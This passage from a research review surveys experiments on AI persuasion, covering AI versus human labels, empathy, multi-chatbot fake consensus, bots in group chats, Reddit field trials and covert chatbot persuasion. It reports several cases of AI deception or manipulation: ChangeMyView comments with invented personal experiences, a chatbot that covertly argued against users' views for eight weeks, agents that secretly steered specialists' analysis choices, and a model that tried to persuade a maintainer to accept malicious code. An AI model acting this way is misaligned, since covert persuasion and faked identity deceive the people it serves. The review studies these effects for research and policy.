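Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports the reverse. In his experiments with S. Jung, people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking with an AI and others with another participant, but a language model wrote every reply and argued against their initial view. People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino does not give the size of these effects.

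When people thought they were facing an AI, they wrote fewer statements of open disagreement, fewer negations, fewer words such as "but" and "however", and fewer reasons in defence of their own position. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little chance of changing an AI's. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade, and many said that its position was fixed in advance or that it could not really hold an opinion. People who do not argue back also do not come up with new reasons for their original view.

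The experiments tested three predictions of this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when participants learned that the AI could be persuaded, because they then argued with it more. It shrank in the same way when participants had the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when they read a message they could not reply to. These results support the explanation more strongly than a link between arguing less and changing one's mind would alone.

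The explanation also fits DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that people argued back more when warned that a chatbot was biased. Knowing that a chatbot is an AI may make people less guarded, but believing that it is biased makes them more so.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out the features of each experiment that might explain the disagreement.

| Experiment | Subject | Supposed human | Could people reply? | More persuasive label |
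|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kalla and colleagues | College fees for undocumented immigrants | Teacher | Yes | No difference detected |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Little-debated policies | Policy expert | No | No difference detected |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs | "Expert" | Yes | No difference detected |
| Goel | False or unsupported beliefs | Expert or layperson | Yes | Human expert |
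| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Yes | Human |
| Tomaino | Everyday opinions | Another participant | Yes | AI |

Whether people could reply does not fully explain why only some experiments found a difference. It could explain the result of the experiment with written messages, where people could not reply, but two other experiments found no difference even though people could. The status of the supposed human does not explain the pattern either. If a supposed AI did better against an ordinary participant than against an expert, it should also have done better than the supposed communication student in the COVID-19 debates.

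The subject may matter more. People have little at stake in when they exercise, so they may not mind that an argument comes from an AI. They may care more about who is advising them on their health. Ballot and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind and add that people may have grown warier of chatbots since the earlier experiments. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and no experiment in the table used the same label on both a trivial and a serious subject.

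An AI label may also make people both less inclined to argue and less inclined to trust, and the balance between the two may depend on the subject. That would produce no difference in some experiments and opposite differences in others. Overall, the evidence suggests that a plain AI label often has little effect on persuasion, and that the direction of any effect is hard to predict.

### Empathy loses value under an AI label

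The label has a more consistent effect on how people respond to sympathy. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies labelled as human or AI. When they thought a person had replied, they rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, felt better and had fewer negative emotions.

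Even suspicion of AI use reduced this benefit. Some participants in the human group came to think the supposed person had used AI to write the reply, and they found it less empathic and supportive. The pattern held for short and long replies and across different delays and language models.

The label mattered most for replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, and less for replies that showed empathy through understanding. One likely reason is that readers can check whether a reply restates a problem correctly, whoever wrote it, whereas "I feel so sad for you" means much less if the speaker can't feel sad.

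Huang-Isherwood, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Not?*, applied the labels to human writing instead. All 126 participants chatted for 30 minutes with trained members of the research team, but some believed their partner was a bot. Those who thought they were talking with a person reported a better relationship with their partner and more interest in politics.

In four experiments with 556 people, however, readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, including replies by trained crisis responders, even when they knew which was which (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*). The readers were judging replies to other people's experiences, not looking for comfort themselves. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, concludes that AI tends to write more empathic text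 than people do, but that readers value that text less once they attribute it to an AI. It also concludes that people still prefer to receive empathy from a person.

### How a label can weaken connection but not the argument

These findings are compatible with the persuasion results because the value of an expression of care depends on someone actually caring, while readers can weigh an argument without knowing who made it. In the tuition experiment, for example, the chatbot argued that young immigrants can't easily become legal residents before college, because they would need an employer to sponsor them for skills they have not yet learned. This explanation also fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI's advantage over human persuaders comes mainly from how much information it provides.

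The tuition experiment tests this idea indirectly. The chatbot had instructions to listen, name people's emotions, show compassion and make itself vulnerable. Nicole did no better than Claude. She should have if people had changed their views because they felt that someone cared about them, since people value the same warmth more from a person. This is further evidence that expressed empathy can accompany persuasion without causing it, although a direct test would measure people's views and how cared for they felt in the same conversations.

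The argument has a limit, because some reasons, such as personal experience, depend on who is speaking. Many of the covert comments on ChangeMyView appealed to experiences that the AI had invented, and labeling the comments as AI-written would have exposed those experiences as false. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to reduce persuasion more for AI messages that sound personal than for the evidence-based ones they tested.

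A label that weakens connection might also make people less likely to come back, which experiments with a single paid conversation would miss.

### What disclosure can and cannot protect

Many lawmakers want people to know when they are dealing with AI. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to design chatbots so that users know they are talking with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set this duty to apply from 2 August 2026. Gallegos and colleagues note that the Act also requires labels on AI-generated content, and that members of the US Congress introduced bills with similar aims in 2023.

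Disclosure has three benefits that don't depend on whether a label makes people harder to persuade. It protects their ability to consent, because someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot can decline to talk or keep private details to themselves. Members of ChangeMyView never had that choice, because the Zurich team concealed its use of AI. Disclosure also protects trust between members of a community, who otherwise have to wonder whether any sympathetic stranger is real. And it lets people decide how much a machine's sympathy is worth to them.

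The experiments also give campaigners and researchers less excuse to hide their use of AI, because a chatbot that is labeled as an AI may persuade about as well as one that is presented as a person. Where a human label does make messages more persuasive, as it did in the COVID-19 debates, the incentive to deceive is stronger and a rule against deception matters more. Goel warns that declining public trust in AI could increase this incentive.

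Disclosure looks unreliable as protection against persuasion. Three of the six experiments in the table detected no difference in persuasion between an AI label and a human one, and if Tomaino is right, disclosure may sometimes make people easier to persuade by discouraging them from arguing. But these experiments all tested one person facing a message or a conversation partner, and people who know that a bot has joined their group may resist it more.

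Lowering people's general trust in AI may not help much either. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. A disclaimer had no effect. A warning beforehand made people trust AI-generated information less, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the false information afterwards reduced that influence, but only the warning and the correction together removed it completely.

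## Chatbots in group discussions

In a group chat or on a forum, other people can see what someone writes, so anyone who changes their mind does so in public. Members can also see which views are common and which ones attract criticism. When several members agree, a reader may take that as a sign that they are right. Anyone can fake such agreement cheaply by using one language model to run several accounts.

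Fake agreement misleads people because agreement is strong evidence only when those who agree reached their views independently. Suppose three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, without consulting one another. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand and all three say yes, the chance they are right is 0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. If three accounts instead run the same model, which is also right 70% of the time, and always give the same answer, the chance they are right is still only 70%.

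### Several AIs that agree

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether the number of chatbots in a discussion affects how persuasive they are. They had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five chatbots, each speaking as a separate participant, and kept the content of the discussion the same. Several chatbots shifted opinions further than one did when they disagreed with participants, and made participants' opinions more extreme when they agreed.

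This difference is one of the few results that extra arguments or information can't explain. Participants also felt more pressure to go along with several agents, and some wrote that they wanted to belong to the group. But five agents did no better than three, and more people rejected their arguments and moved further away from them. That last result may be due to chance, since each version had only about 30 people.

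In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put each of 127 participants in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents and varied how the agents agreed. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant. In another, one opposed the participant and two offered support. A third version began like the second, but the two supporters switched sides one after the other.

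On questions of fact, people changed their opinions fastest when all three agents opposed them. On questions of value, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Lee and Lee conclude that the pattern of agreement among the agents matters independently of what they say. But three opponents also present more opposing arguments than one, so the experiment by Song and colleagues is better evidence for this conclusion.

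The difference between facts and values fits earlier research. According to *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, machines reliably influence people by providing information, but only sometimes through pressure to fit in.

Participants' comments also suggest that fake agreement can fail when the agents sound repetitive or scripted. People often inferred that such agents were coordinating and kept their own view. Some dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and considered the lone dissenter more independent. When agents switched sides without explanation, some people became more confident in the view the agents were moving towards, while others suspected a set-up.

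### An AI that changes its mind first

An AI can also join a conversation as a fellow listener. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people in Japan discussed healthy eating with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. For three-quarters of them, the chatbot also tried to persuade a second chatbot, Yuu, which was openly described as a "dialogue agent". Yuu responded sceptically for two turns, and in the third it either accepted the argument or remained unconvinced.

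Some participants first had a five-turn icebreaker with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning, in which Yuu talked about itself, expressed empathy and asked questions. The researchers measured attitude change on a five-point scale by comparing how people ate before the conversation with how they wanted to eat afterwards. The table shows each version's effect compared with a conversation without Yuu, calculated from the differences between groups that Sasaki and Inaba report.

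| What Yuu did | Icebreaker | Attitude change compared with no second agent, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the argument | Yes | +0.27 |
| Accepted the argument | No | −0.16 |
| Refused to agree | Yes | −0.36 |

Only the last of these differences is statistically reliable. After an icebreaker, people changed 0.63 points more when Yuu accepted the argument than when it refused, but much of that gap arose because refusal made the argument less persuasive. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a dissenting AI can block persuasion than that an agreeing one adds to it.

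Participants' own acceptance rose sharply in the third turn, when Yuu gave in. Part of that rise may be recovery, because while Yuu was sceptical they had been less accepting than people without a second agent. They also rated their acceptance afterwards, and had begun the study by practising how to judge whether an agent had been persuaded, so they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

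The icebreaker raised attitude change by 0.43 points when Yuu, a fellow listener, accepted the argument. This is rare evidence that rapport can increase persuasion, though the rapport was with Yuu and not the persuader. Participants may have seen Yuu as a companion in the same position, which is close to a shared social identity.

The icebreaker may instead have made people readier to improve their habits in general, because it covered whichever of the three habits the participant had rated worst. That was not enough by itself, since the people who met the refusing Yuu also had an icebreaker and changed least. Nobody met the refusing Yuu without an icebreaker, so the experiment can't show whether rapport also strengthens the effect of a refusal.

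### Bots in groups of five and in pairs

*Automated influencers* (2026) reports two experiments on how bots affect people's attitudes to the environment. The first involved 718 people in groups of five, and the second 633 people in pairs. Both compared four bot strategies with a control condition. An extreme bot takes a position far from the middle, and an escalating bot agrees mildly at first and then more strongly. A mimicking bot copies the person it is talking to, and a scaffolding bot builds step by step on what that person already accepts.

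In the groups, people more easily detected bots that behaved less like humans, such as the extreme bot. Knowing that a bot was present increased reactance (the urge to resist when people feel someone is trying to control their thinking) and often reinforced their existing attitudes. Bots were better at shifting attitudes in pairs, especially when they used subtle strategies such as scaffolding or escalating agreement.

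Talking with bots also affected how much participants identified with their group. The study interprets this as a sign that bots can change the social meaning of an attitude. For example, eating less meat might come to seem like something "people like us" do. According to self-categorization theory, the more strongly people identify with a group, the more weight they give to its apparent view.

The contrast between groups and pairs is suggestive, but it comes from two separate experiments, so people weren't randomly assigned to a group or a pair. Whether people recognized a bot also depended on how it behaved. Those who did will often have met an extreme one, and its extremism could have put them off even if they had thought it was human.

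### Why a known bot might provoke resistance

In one-to-one conversations, a plain AI label often makes little difference to persuasion. People may react more strongly in groups because a bot that turns up among the members suggests that somebody wanted to pass it off as one of them, whereas a chatbot that introduces itself as an AI and gives its reasons is open about what it is doing.

Several results support this explanation. Yuu was openly an AI and still influenced people, although no other humans were present. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that their bot widened the range of views people expressed even when it was disclosed as an AI. So people do not automatically dismiss a known bot. Lee and Lee's participants also suspected coordination, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about political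 slant weakened ChatGPT's influence while a general reminder about bias did not.

The experiments also measure different outcomes. Vuk and colleagues looked at the range of arguments, which can grow without anyone changing their mind. Cooperation seems more sensitive to labels. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025), 4,171 people were told they were dealing with either a bot or a human. Those told it was a bot cooperated less, both with that partner and with the next human they met.

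But differences in what the studies measured can't be the whole explanation, because *Automated influencers* measured attitudes, as the one-to-one experiments did. Reactance is not unique to groups either. In the one-to-one debates run by Ballot and colleagues, people who knew they were debating an AI also saw it as a threat to their freedom.

The remaining possible explanation is the presence of other people. If someone in a group of five knows that one of the other four is a bot, but not which one, each member who disagrees has a one-in-four chance of being fake. That gives the person a reason to discount everyone. In a private chat, the user knows which messages come from the AI and can judge its argument without doubting anyone else.

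People are also poor at judging whose views to discount. *Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) found that users of Twitter, now X, tried to avoid interacting with bots, but their partisan leanings led them to systematically misjudge which accounts were bots. People may therefore suspect real members and overlook some bots.

Knowing that bots are present does not always change how people act in a group. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025) had 1,997 people play an online game that rewarded them for choosing the less popular option. Participants who knew the other players were bots expected them to behave differently, but made much the same decisions as those who did not know. Whether or not they knew, 30% of participants followed the majority, although this worked against them.

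People's responses may also depend on how many bots are in the group. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents in groups of 24. Over 40 rounds, members met in changing pairs and described the same abstract shape, so that a common description could emerge. When agents made up half the group or less, people were less willing to adopt wording from partners they judged to be AI. When agents made up three-quarters, that reluctance disappeared and even reversed.

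Yet people in the groups with mostly AI members agreed less with their group's final description. They seem to have complied with a norm without accepting it. Chen and colleagues likewise attribute the agents' influence in these groups more to conformity than to persuasion. The result for the largest share of agents comes from six human participants. People also care less about how to describe a shape than about a political belief. Participants had to guess who was an AI, and may have blamed AI for wording they disliked.

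Suspicion about a bot's purpose is the best-supported explanation so far, because participants openly identified as AI can influence a discussion, while people resist what looks like coordination. The effect of other people's presence is still untested, because none of these experiments compared the same bot, with the same label, in a group and in a private chat. A direct test would keep the bot's messages constant, randomly vary whether other people are present and whether participants know about the bot, and record everyone's views privately.

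### Chatbots that influence a discussion without joining it

A chatbot can also affect a discussion by preparing someone for it. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, 83 people first talked with a chatbot about whether economic growth can help the environment. The chatbot opposed them, supported them or gave both sides. They then discussed the topic with another person, who was in fact a research assistant. The assistant followed a script, disagreeing at first and gradually moving towards a consensus.

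People who had talked with the supportive chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges with this person, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. Open disagreement was rare in all three groups. Only the difference between the supportive and opposing chatbots was statistically reliable. That result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated each exchange as independent even though each person contributed about six.

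Participants trusted the opposing chatbot least, at 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.5 for the balanced chatbot and 5.2 for the supportive one. But the opposing chatbot had changed the most opinions. The researchers recorded those changes before the second discussion, so they don't show whether participants kept their new opinions after talking with a human.

AI can also suggest messages for people to send one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) tested this with 557 Americans in 60 sessions. Participants discussed a divisive topic in small groups for four rounds of three minutes, and after each round they could stay, join another group or start a new one. Some had no help, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o that they could send, edit or ignore.

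In one version, the researchers told the model to "reinforce the participant's stance (even if it is divisive)". In the other, the model also received the views of the other group members, along with instructions to acknowledge their points, look for common ground and sound cooperative while staying true to the participant's own view. This second kind of help, which the researchers call relational, resembles conversational receptiveness.

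They measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a group, where 0 means random mixing and 1 means like-minded people always group together. Over the session, the correlation fell by an average of 0.135 with relational suggestions, but stayed level or rose slightly without AI. Stance-reinforcing suggestions did not significantly change it, although the groups' average opinions moved apart faster than without AI. The published estimates imply that the effects of the two kinds of suggestion differed by about 0.05 per round, with an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.09.

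Changes of opinion had little to do with this, as only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point. People switched groups about equally often with and without AI, but the groups they moved to differed. Groups that exchanged many positive messages tended to become more mixed in the next round, though this is only a correlation because the researchers did not randomize the tone of the messages.

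The suggestions had this effect even though a quarter of the people offered relational suggestions never used them. The people who relied on the AI most also wrote the most messages, so its tone could spread through a conversation even when many members wrote their own messages.

In a later experiment with 154 people, Huq and colleagues replaced the suggestions with an on-screen reminder to acknowledge others and find common ground. Messages became slightly more positive, but segregation did not fall. People may find it hard to follow such advice in the middle of an argument, whereas a ready-made message takes one click. Participants who were given AI suggestions sent 96% of the ones they used unchanged.

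Huq and colleagues observed whom people chose to talk with instead of asking them, which the experiments on empathetic chatbots did not do. Considerate wording barely changed people's positions, but it helped people with different opinions stay in the same groups, at least among strangers in a half-hour study.

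## Field trials in communities and everyday use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers paid people to hold a conversation and then asked for their views. Outside a study, a chatbot first has to get people to talk to it, and the subject has to come up. Field experiments include at least one of these hurdles, so they give a better idea of what chatbots achieve in ordinary use.

### Rebukes on Twitter before ChatGPT

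Researchers tested both shared identity and empathy on Twitter before modern chatbots existed. For *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2017), the political scientist Kevin Munger ran accounts that rebuked white men for using a racist slur. The accounts seemed to belong to white or Black men and had either many followers or few. Men rebuked by a white account with many followers used the slur less afterwards. This suggests that shared identity helps most when the speaker also seems to have some standing in the group.

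In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) studied 1,350 users who had posted xenophobic messages. Replies that appealed to empathy led users to delete more of their hateful posts and to write slightly fewer over the next four weeks, by about 0.1 standard deviations. Humour and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect. The successful replies asked users to think of those they had hurt, rather than expressing empathy towards the users themselves.

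Neither experiment needed the users' cooperation, because the rebuke appeared among the replies they received. Users do have to agree to a conversation with a chatbot.

### Chatbots for people who post toxic comments

Foote and colleagues tested such conversations on Reddit with the moderators' permission. They approached 58 communities, and seven took part, ranging from r/unitedstatesofindia (464,000 members) to r/aww (37 million). Between August 2023 and April 2024, they invited 7,393 users to talk with a chatbot. Each user had posted a comment that moderators or their automated tools removed and that separate software rated as toxic. The invitation came openly from a bot built by university researchers and offered no payment.

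Only 893 people (12%) accepted. The researchers then randomly assigned 553 of them to a chatbot and 340 to a control group that got no chatbot messages.

In the first wave, the chatbot asked people why they had written the removed comment. One version told stories about the harm toxic comments do, another cited the community's rules and norms, and a third had no particular strategy. Many people became defensive or found the chatbot condescending. For the second wave, the researchers made the chatbot more casual and had it ask about online behaviour in general. It opened by asking either what makes an online conversation productive or whether the person had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of.

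Conversations were usually short, with a median of three messages from each side, but many people took them seriously. Some asked for advice on staying out of fights, and others explained where their habits came from. One wrote, "The way I was raised, if you're not pushing back, you're losing." Those who tried to provoke the chatbot got calm replies and tended to give up.

Conversations went better with the second approach. Among people who answered the chatbot's first question, the share who reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%, and the share who were hostile fell from 29% to 11%. But the softer invitation attracted fewer people. About 20% accepted in the first wave and 9% in the second, and of those assigned to a chatbot, 89% and 74% answered its first question. If everyone who accepted had met a chatbot, about two in every 100 people invited would have had a reflective conversation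 in either wave (0.20 × 0.89 × 0.12 ≈ 0.021 and 0.09 × 0.74 × 0.34 ≈ 0.023). The second approach may therefore have improved conversations as much by filtering out uncooperative people as by making people more cooperative.

### No measurable change in behaviour

The researchers compared each person's comments in the four weeks before the removal with those in the four weeks after it. The table shows how people assigned to a chatbot differed from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The published estimates for toxicity are in units of two standard deviations, so the table doubles them to convert them to standard deviations.

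| Outcome | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity of comments, in standard deviations | −0.09 (−0.32 to 0.15) | +0.05 (−0.13 to 0.22) |
| Share of comments that were toxic, in standard deviations | −0.04 (−0.28 to 0.19) | +0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) |
| Had another comment removed, in percentage points | −2.4 (−13.2 to 8.4) | +0.2 (−8.0 to 8.5) |
| Suspended by Reddit, in percentage points | Not measured | −0.8 (−6.3 to 4.6) |

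None of these differences is statistically significant. The average of the two waves, weighted by precision, shows almost exactly zero effect on toxicity, with an interval of about 0.14 standard deviations either way. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a reduction of 0.1 standard deviations, the size that empathetic replies produced on Twitter.

The researchers randomized people after they had agreed to take part, so both groups consisted of people willing to talk, and the low acceptance rate does not bias the comparison. However, the estimate covers only people who accepted, and the 88% who ignored or declined the invitation might have reacted quite differently.

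It also limits what such a chatbot could do for a community. Suppose the conversation had cut toxic comments by a fifth among participants, who were 12% of those invited, and that participants would otherwise have posted as many toxic comments per person as the rest. Toxic comments from the whole invited group would have fallen by only 2.4% (0.12 × 20%). The estimates in the table are diluted similarly, but less, because they include people who agreed to take part and then never answered the chatbot.

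People in the control group had also received the invitation, which in the first wave told them that one of their comments had been flagged as toxic. If that message alone made people think, the experiment could detect only the conversation's additional effect.

Foote and colleagues suggest that the people who had good conversations may have been occasional offenders with little to improve. People with a more toxic history tended to have more hostile conversations, but that history, together with their activity and community, explained less than 5% of the variation in hostility. There was also plenty of room for improvement overall, since roughly 70% of people in the control groups in the first wave and 58% in the second had another comment removed within four weeks.

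A simpler explanation is that agreeing with a chatbot is easier than changing a habit. Many participants already knew that their comments were toxic, and some considered them justified. The chatbot could give them reasons to stop, but they weren't talking to it the next time someone insulted them. Some may also have expressed regret just to be polite. People who reflected did not improve measurably more than people who didn't, which fits either explanation.

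The researchers told every version of the chatbot to be kind and empathetic, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether empathy works. It does show that an empathetic manner is not enough to produce a large change in behaviour, even though some people found the conversations moving. The version that cited community norms did no better than the others. Self-categorization theory would predict this result if users saw the bot as an outsider telling them their own group's rules, but the researchers did not measure how users saw it.

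### Awards from people and bots

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* tested a much lighter intervention, which avoids the problem of acceptance. Researchers gave Reddit users an award worth about a dollar for a post or comment. The award came from either an account that looked human or an obvious bot, with a short message that praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The two account types and four messages made eight groups, and a ninth, the control group, received nothing. The 2,442 users were all fairly new to Reddit and posted on uncontroversial subjects.

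Award recipients were more likely to reply, usually in a friendly way, when the giver seemed human. This fits the finding that people value warmth more when they attribute it to a person. But neither kind of award made people post more over the next 12 hours, regardless of what the award was for.

People who received lottery awards from the bot wrote fewer and shorter contributions than the control group, but this may well be a fluke. Comparing eight kinds of award with the control group on two measures of activity gives 16 tests, and the smaller of the two p-values for lottery awards, 0.009, would not be significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The researchers had planned to correct for multiple tests but reported uncorrected values.

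The experiment provides only indirect evidence about persuasion, because it measured activity rather than opinions and tested the effect of praising people's empathy rather than showing them empathy. Someone who appears to be human can get a friendlier response than a bot without having more influence on what people do next.

### Eight weeks of covert arguments

Kalla studied hidden persuasion by a chatbot that people use for other things. The 3,160 participants were in three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

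Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 10.6 times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. This 21-to-1 ratio is imprecise because the smaller effect is rounded and could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 points.

The covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations might not differ from zero. If the three groups were equally large, each had about 1,050 people. Without adjusting for people's earlier answers, the 95% interval around a difference between two groups would extend about 0.09 standard deviations either way. Adjustment would narrow the interval, but an effect this small is hard to measure with this many people.

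Exposure is the most obvious reason for the gap. Everyone in the open conversation heard the arguments, but the covert chatbot could make them only when the topic came up, and people mostly use chatbots for other things. If one user in ten ever raised the policy, and the arguments moved those users by the full 0.36 standard deviations while nobody else changed, the average effect would be 0.036, almost exactly the observed result.

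The average would be the same if every user raised the policy but the covert arguments were only a tenth as effective as the open ones. This is also plausible, because open persuasion seems to work by giving many facts for one side, and a chatbot that hides its purpose cannot fill its replies with two dozen of them. Timing probably also contributed, since the open conversation came at the end, while the effects of some covert arguments had weeks to wear off.

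The total effect matters most for judging a chatbot that behaves like this one, but predicting the effect of a different chatbot depends on which of the two explanations is right. If the main obstacle was lack of exposure, a chatbot that steered conversations towards politics could have more influence, though users might notice and leave. If covert arguments are inherently weak, raising the subject more often would increase its influence less.

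Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This conclusion is well supported for a single policy that users rarely have reason to discuss, but less certain for subjects on which people ask a chatbot what to think.

### Advice inside a task

Exposure is guaranteed when the AI is helping with the decision itself. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to expand or end a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants did not know this, and the agent made the best honest case for its side.

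Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically reliable. When asked to justify their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

These decisions differ from political opinions. The specialists had no prior loyalty to either option, and both were reasonable, so they gave up little by following the agent. The researchers also can't tell whether participants were persuaded (acceptance) or just went along (compliance). Still, an AI had a great deal of influence over these specialists, who had brought it a question, and very little over the people in the eight-week experiment, who were busy with something else.

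### Is AI persuasion rare outside experiments?

Several writers argue that the main obstacle is getting people's attention. The psychologist David Rand, who worked on the conspiracy experiments, points out in AIhub's *ai chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI, or 0.9%, which is far below even the 12% on Reddit.

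Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes the fullest case that the effects seen in studies have not appeared in everyday use. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections found that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot's text messages. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters targeted.

An hour is a demanding standard, since conversations in the large British experiments lasted about nine minutes. But even if all 1,700 people who replied had moved ten points on a 100-point scale, the average shift across everyone targeted would be only 0.17 points. The figure also doesn't measure persuasion alone. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns used the technology to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

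Persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional methods, according to an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that includes the expense of reaching people. Felix Simon of Oxford University cites the estimate in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). Running the chatbot costs very little, so most of the $48 to $75 presumably goes to getting people's attention, an expense AI has not removed.

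Tadepalli's evidence from election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. If the advertisements had been effective, they should have helped Republicans beat their polls, but polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. However, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The advertisements were also one-way messages, so we can infer little from them about the effects of conversation.

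Foreign influence operations have apparently achieved little too. OpenAI's first report on such operations, published in 2024, described five that used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some operations used chatbots to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The main objection is that these are only the operations that people detected. An effective covert campaign may go unnoticed. ChangeMyView's moderators, for example, learned of the Zurich experiment only when the researchers told them. But that experiment reached an audience already open to counter-arguments, which most covert campaigns would have to find.

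*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists reports of AI use in extremist recruitment and in false identities for job applicants. It also describes a test in which a model tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. AISI cautions that such examples do not show how effective AI influence is.

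The absence of visible effects is therefore better evidence against large effects than against small ones. If chatbots were shifting millions of votes by ten or twenty points, polls and election results would probably look unusual. A one-point shift would be indistinguishable from ordinary polling error, even if no one tried to hide it.

Small effects could still matter at scale. If a chatbot with ten million users had the one-point effect that Kalla found, about 100,000 people would change their answer on the policy. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* cites earlier work suggesting that many weakly persuasive bots can have considerable influence together, because the people they influence then influence others. In that experiment, however, the awards did not lead other users to respond more to the recipients' later posts.

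The scale argument holds only if the shift is real, lasts until people act on it, and concerns an issue that affects what they do. The effects of even strong conversations mostly fade within months, although a chatbot that people use every day could keep renewing its influence.

It also matters who controls the chatbot, because a political campaign has to find an audience, while a company whose chatbot millions of people already use does not. 虎嗅网's commentary makes this point about a future in which people go through one AI to search, shop and get political information. Such a company could also influence people on hundreds of subjects instead of one. If people used several chatbots that leaned in different directions, some of those effects would cancel out.
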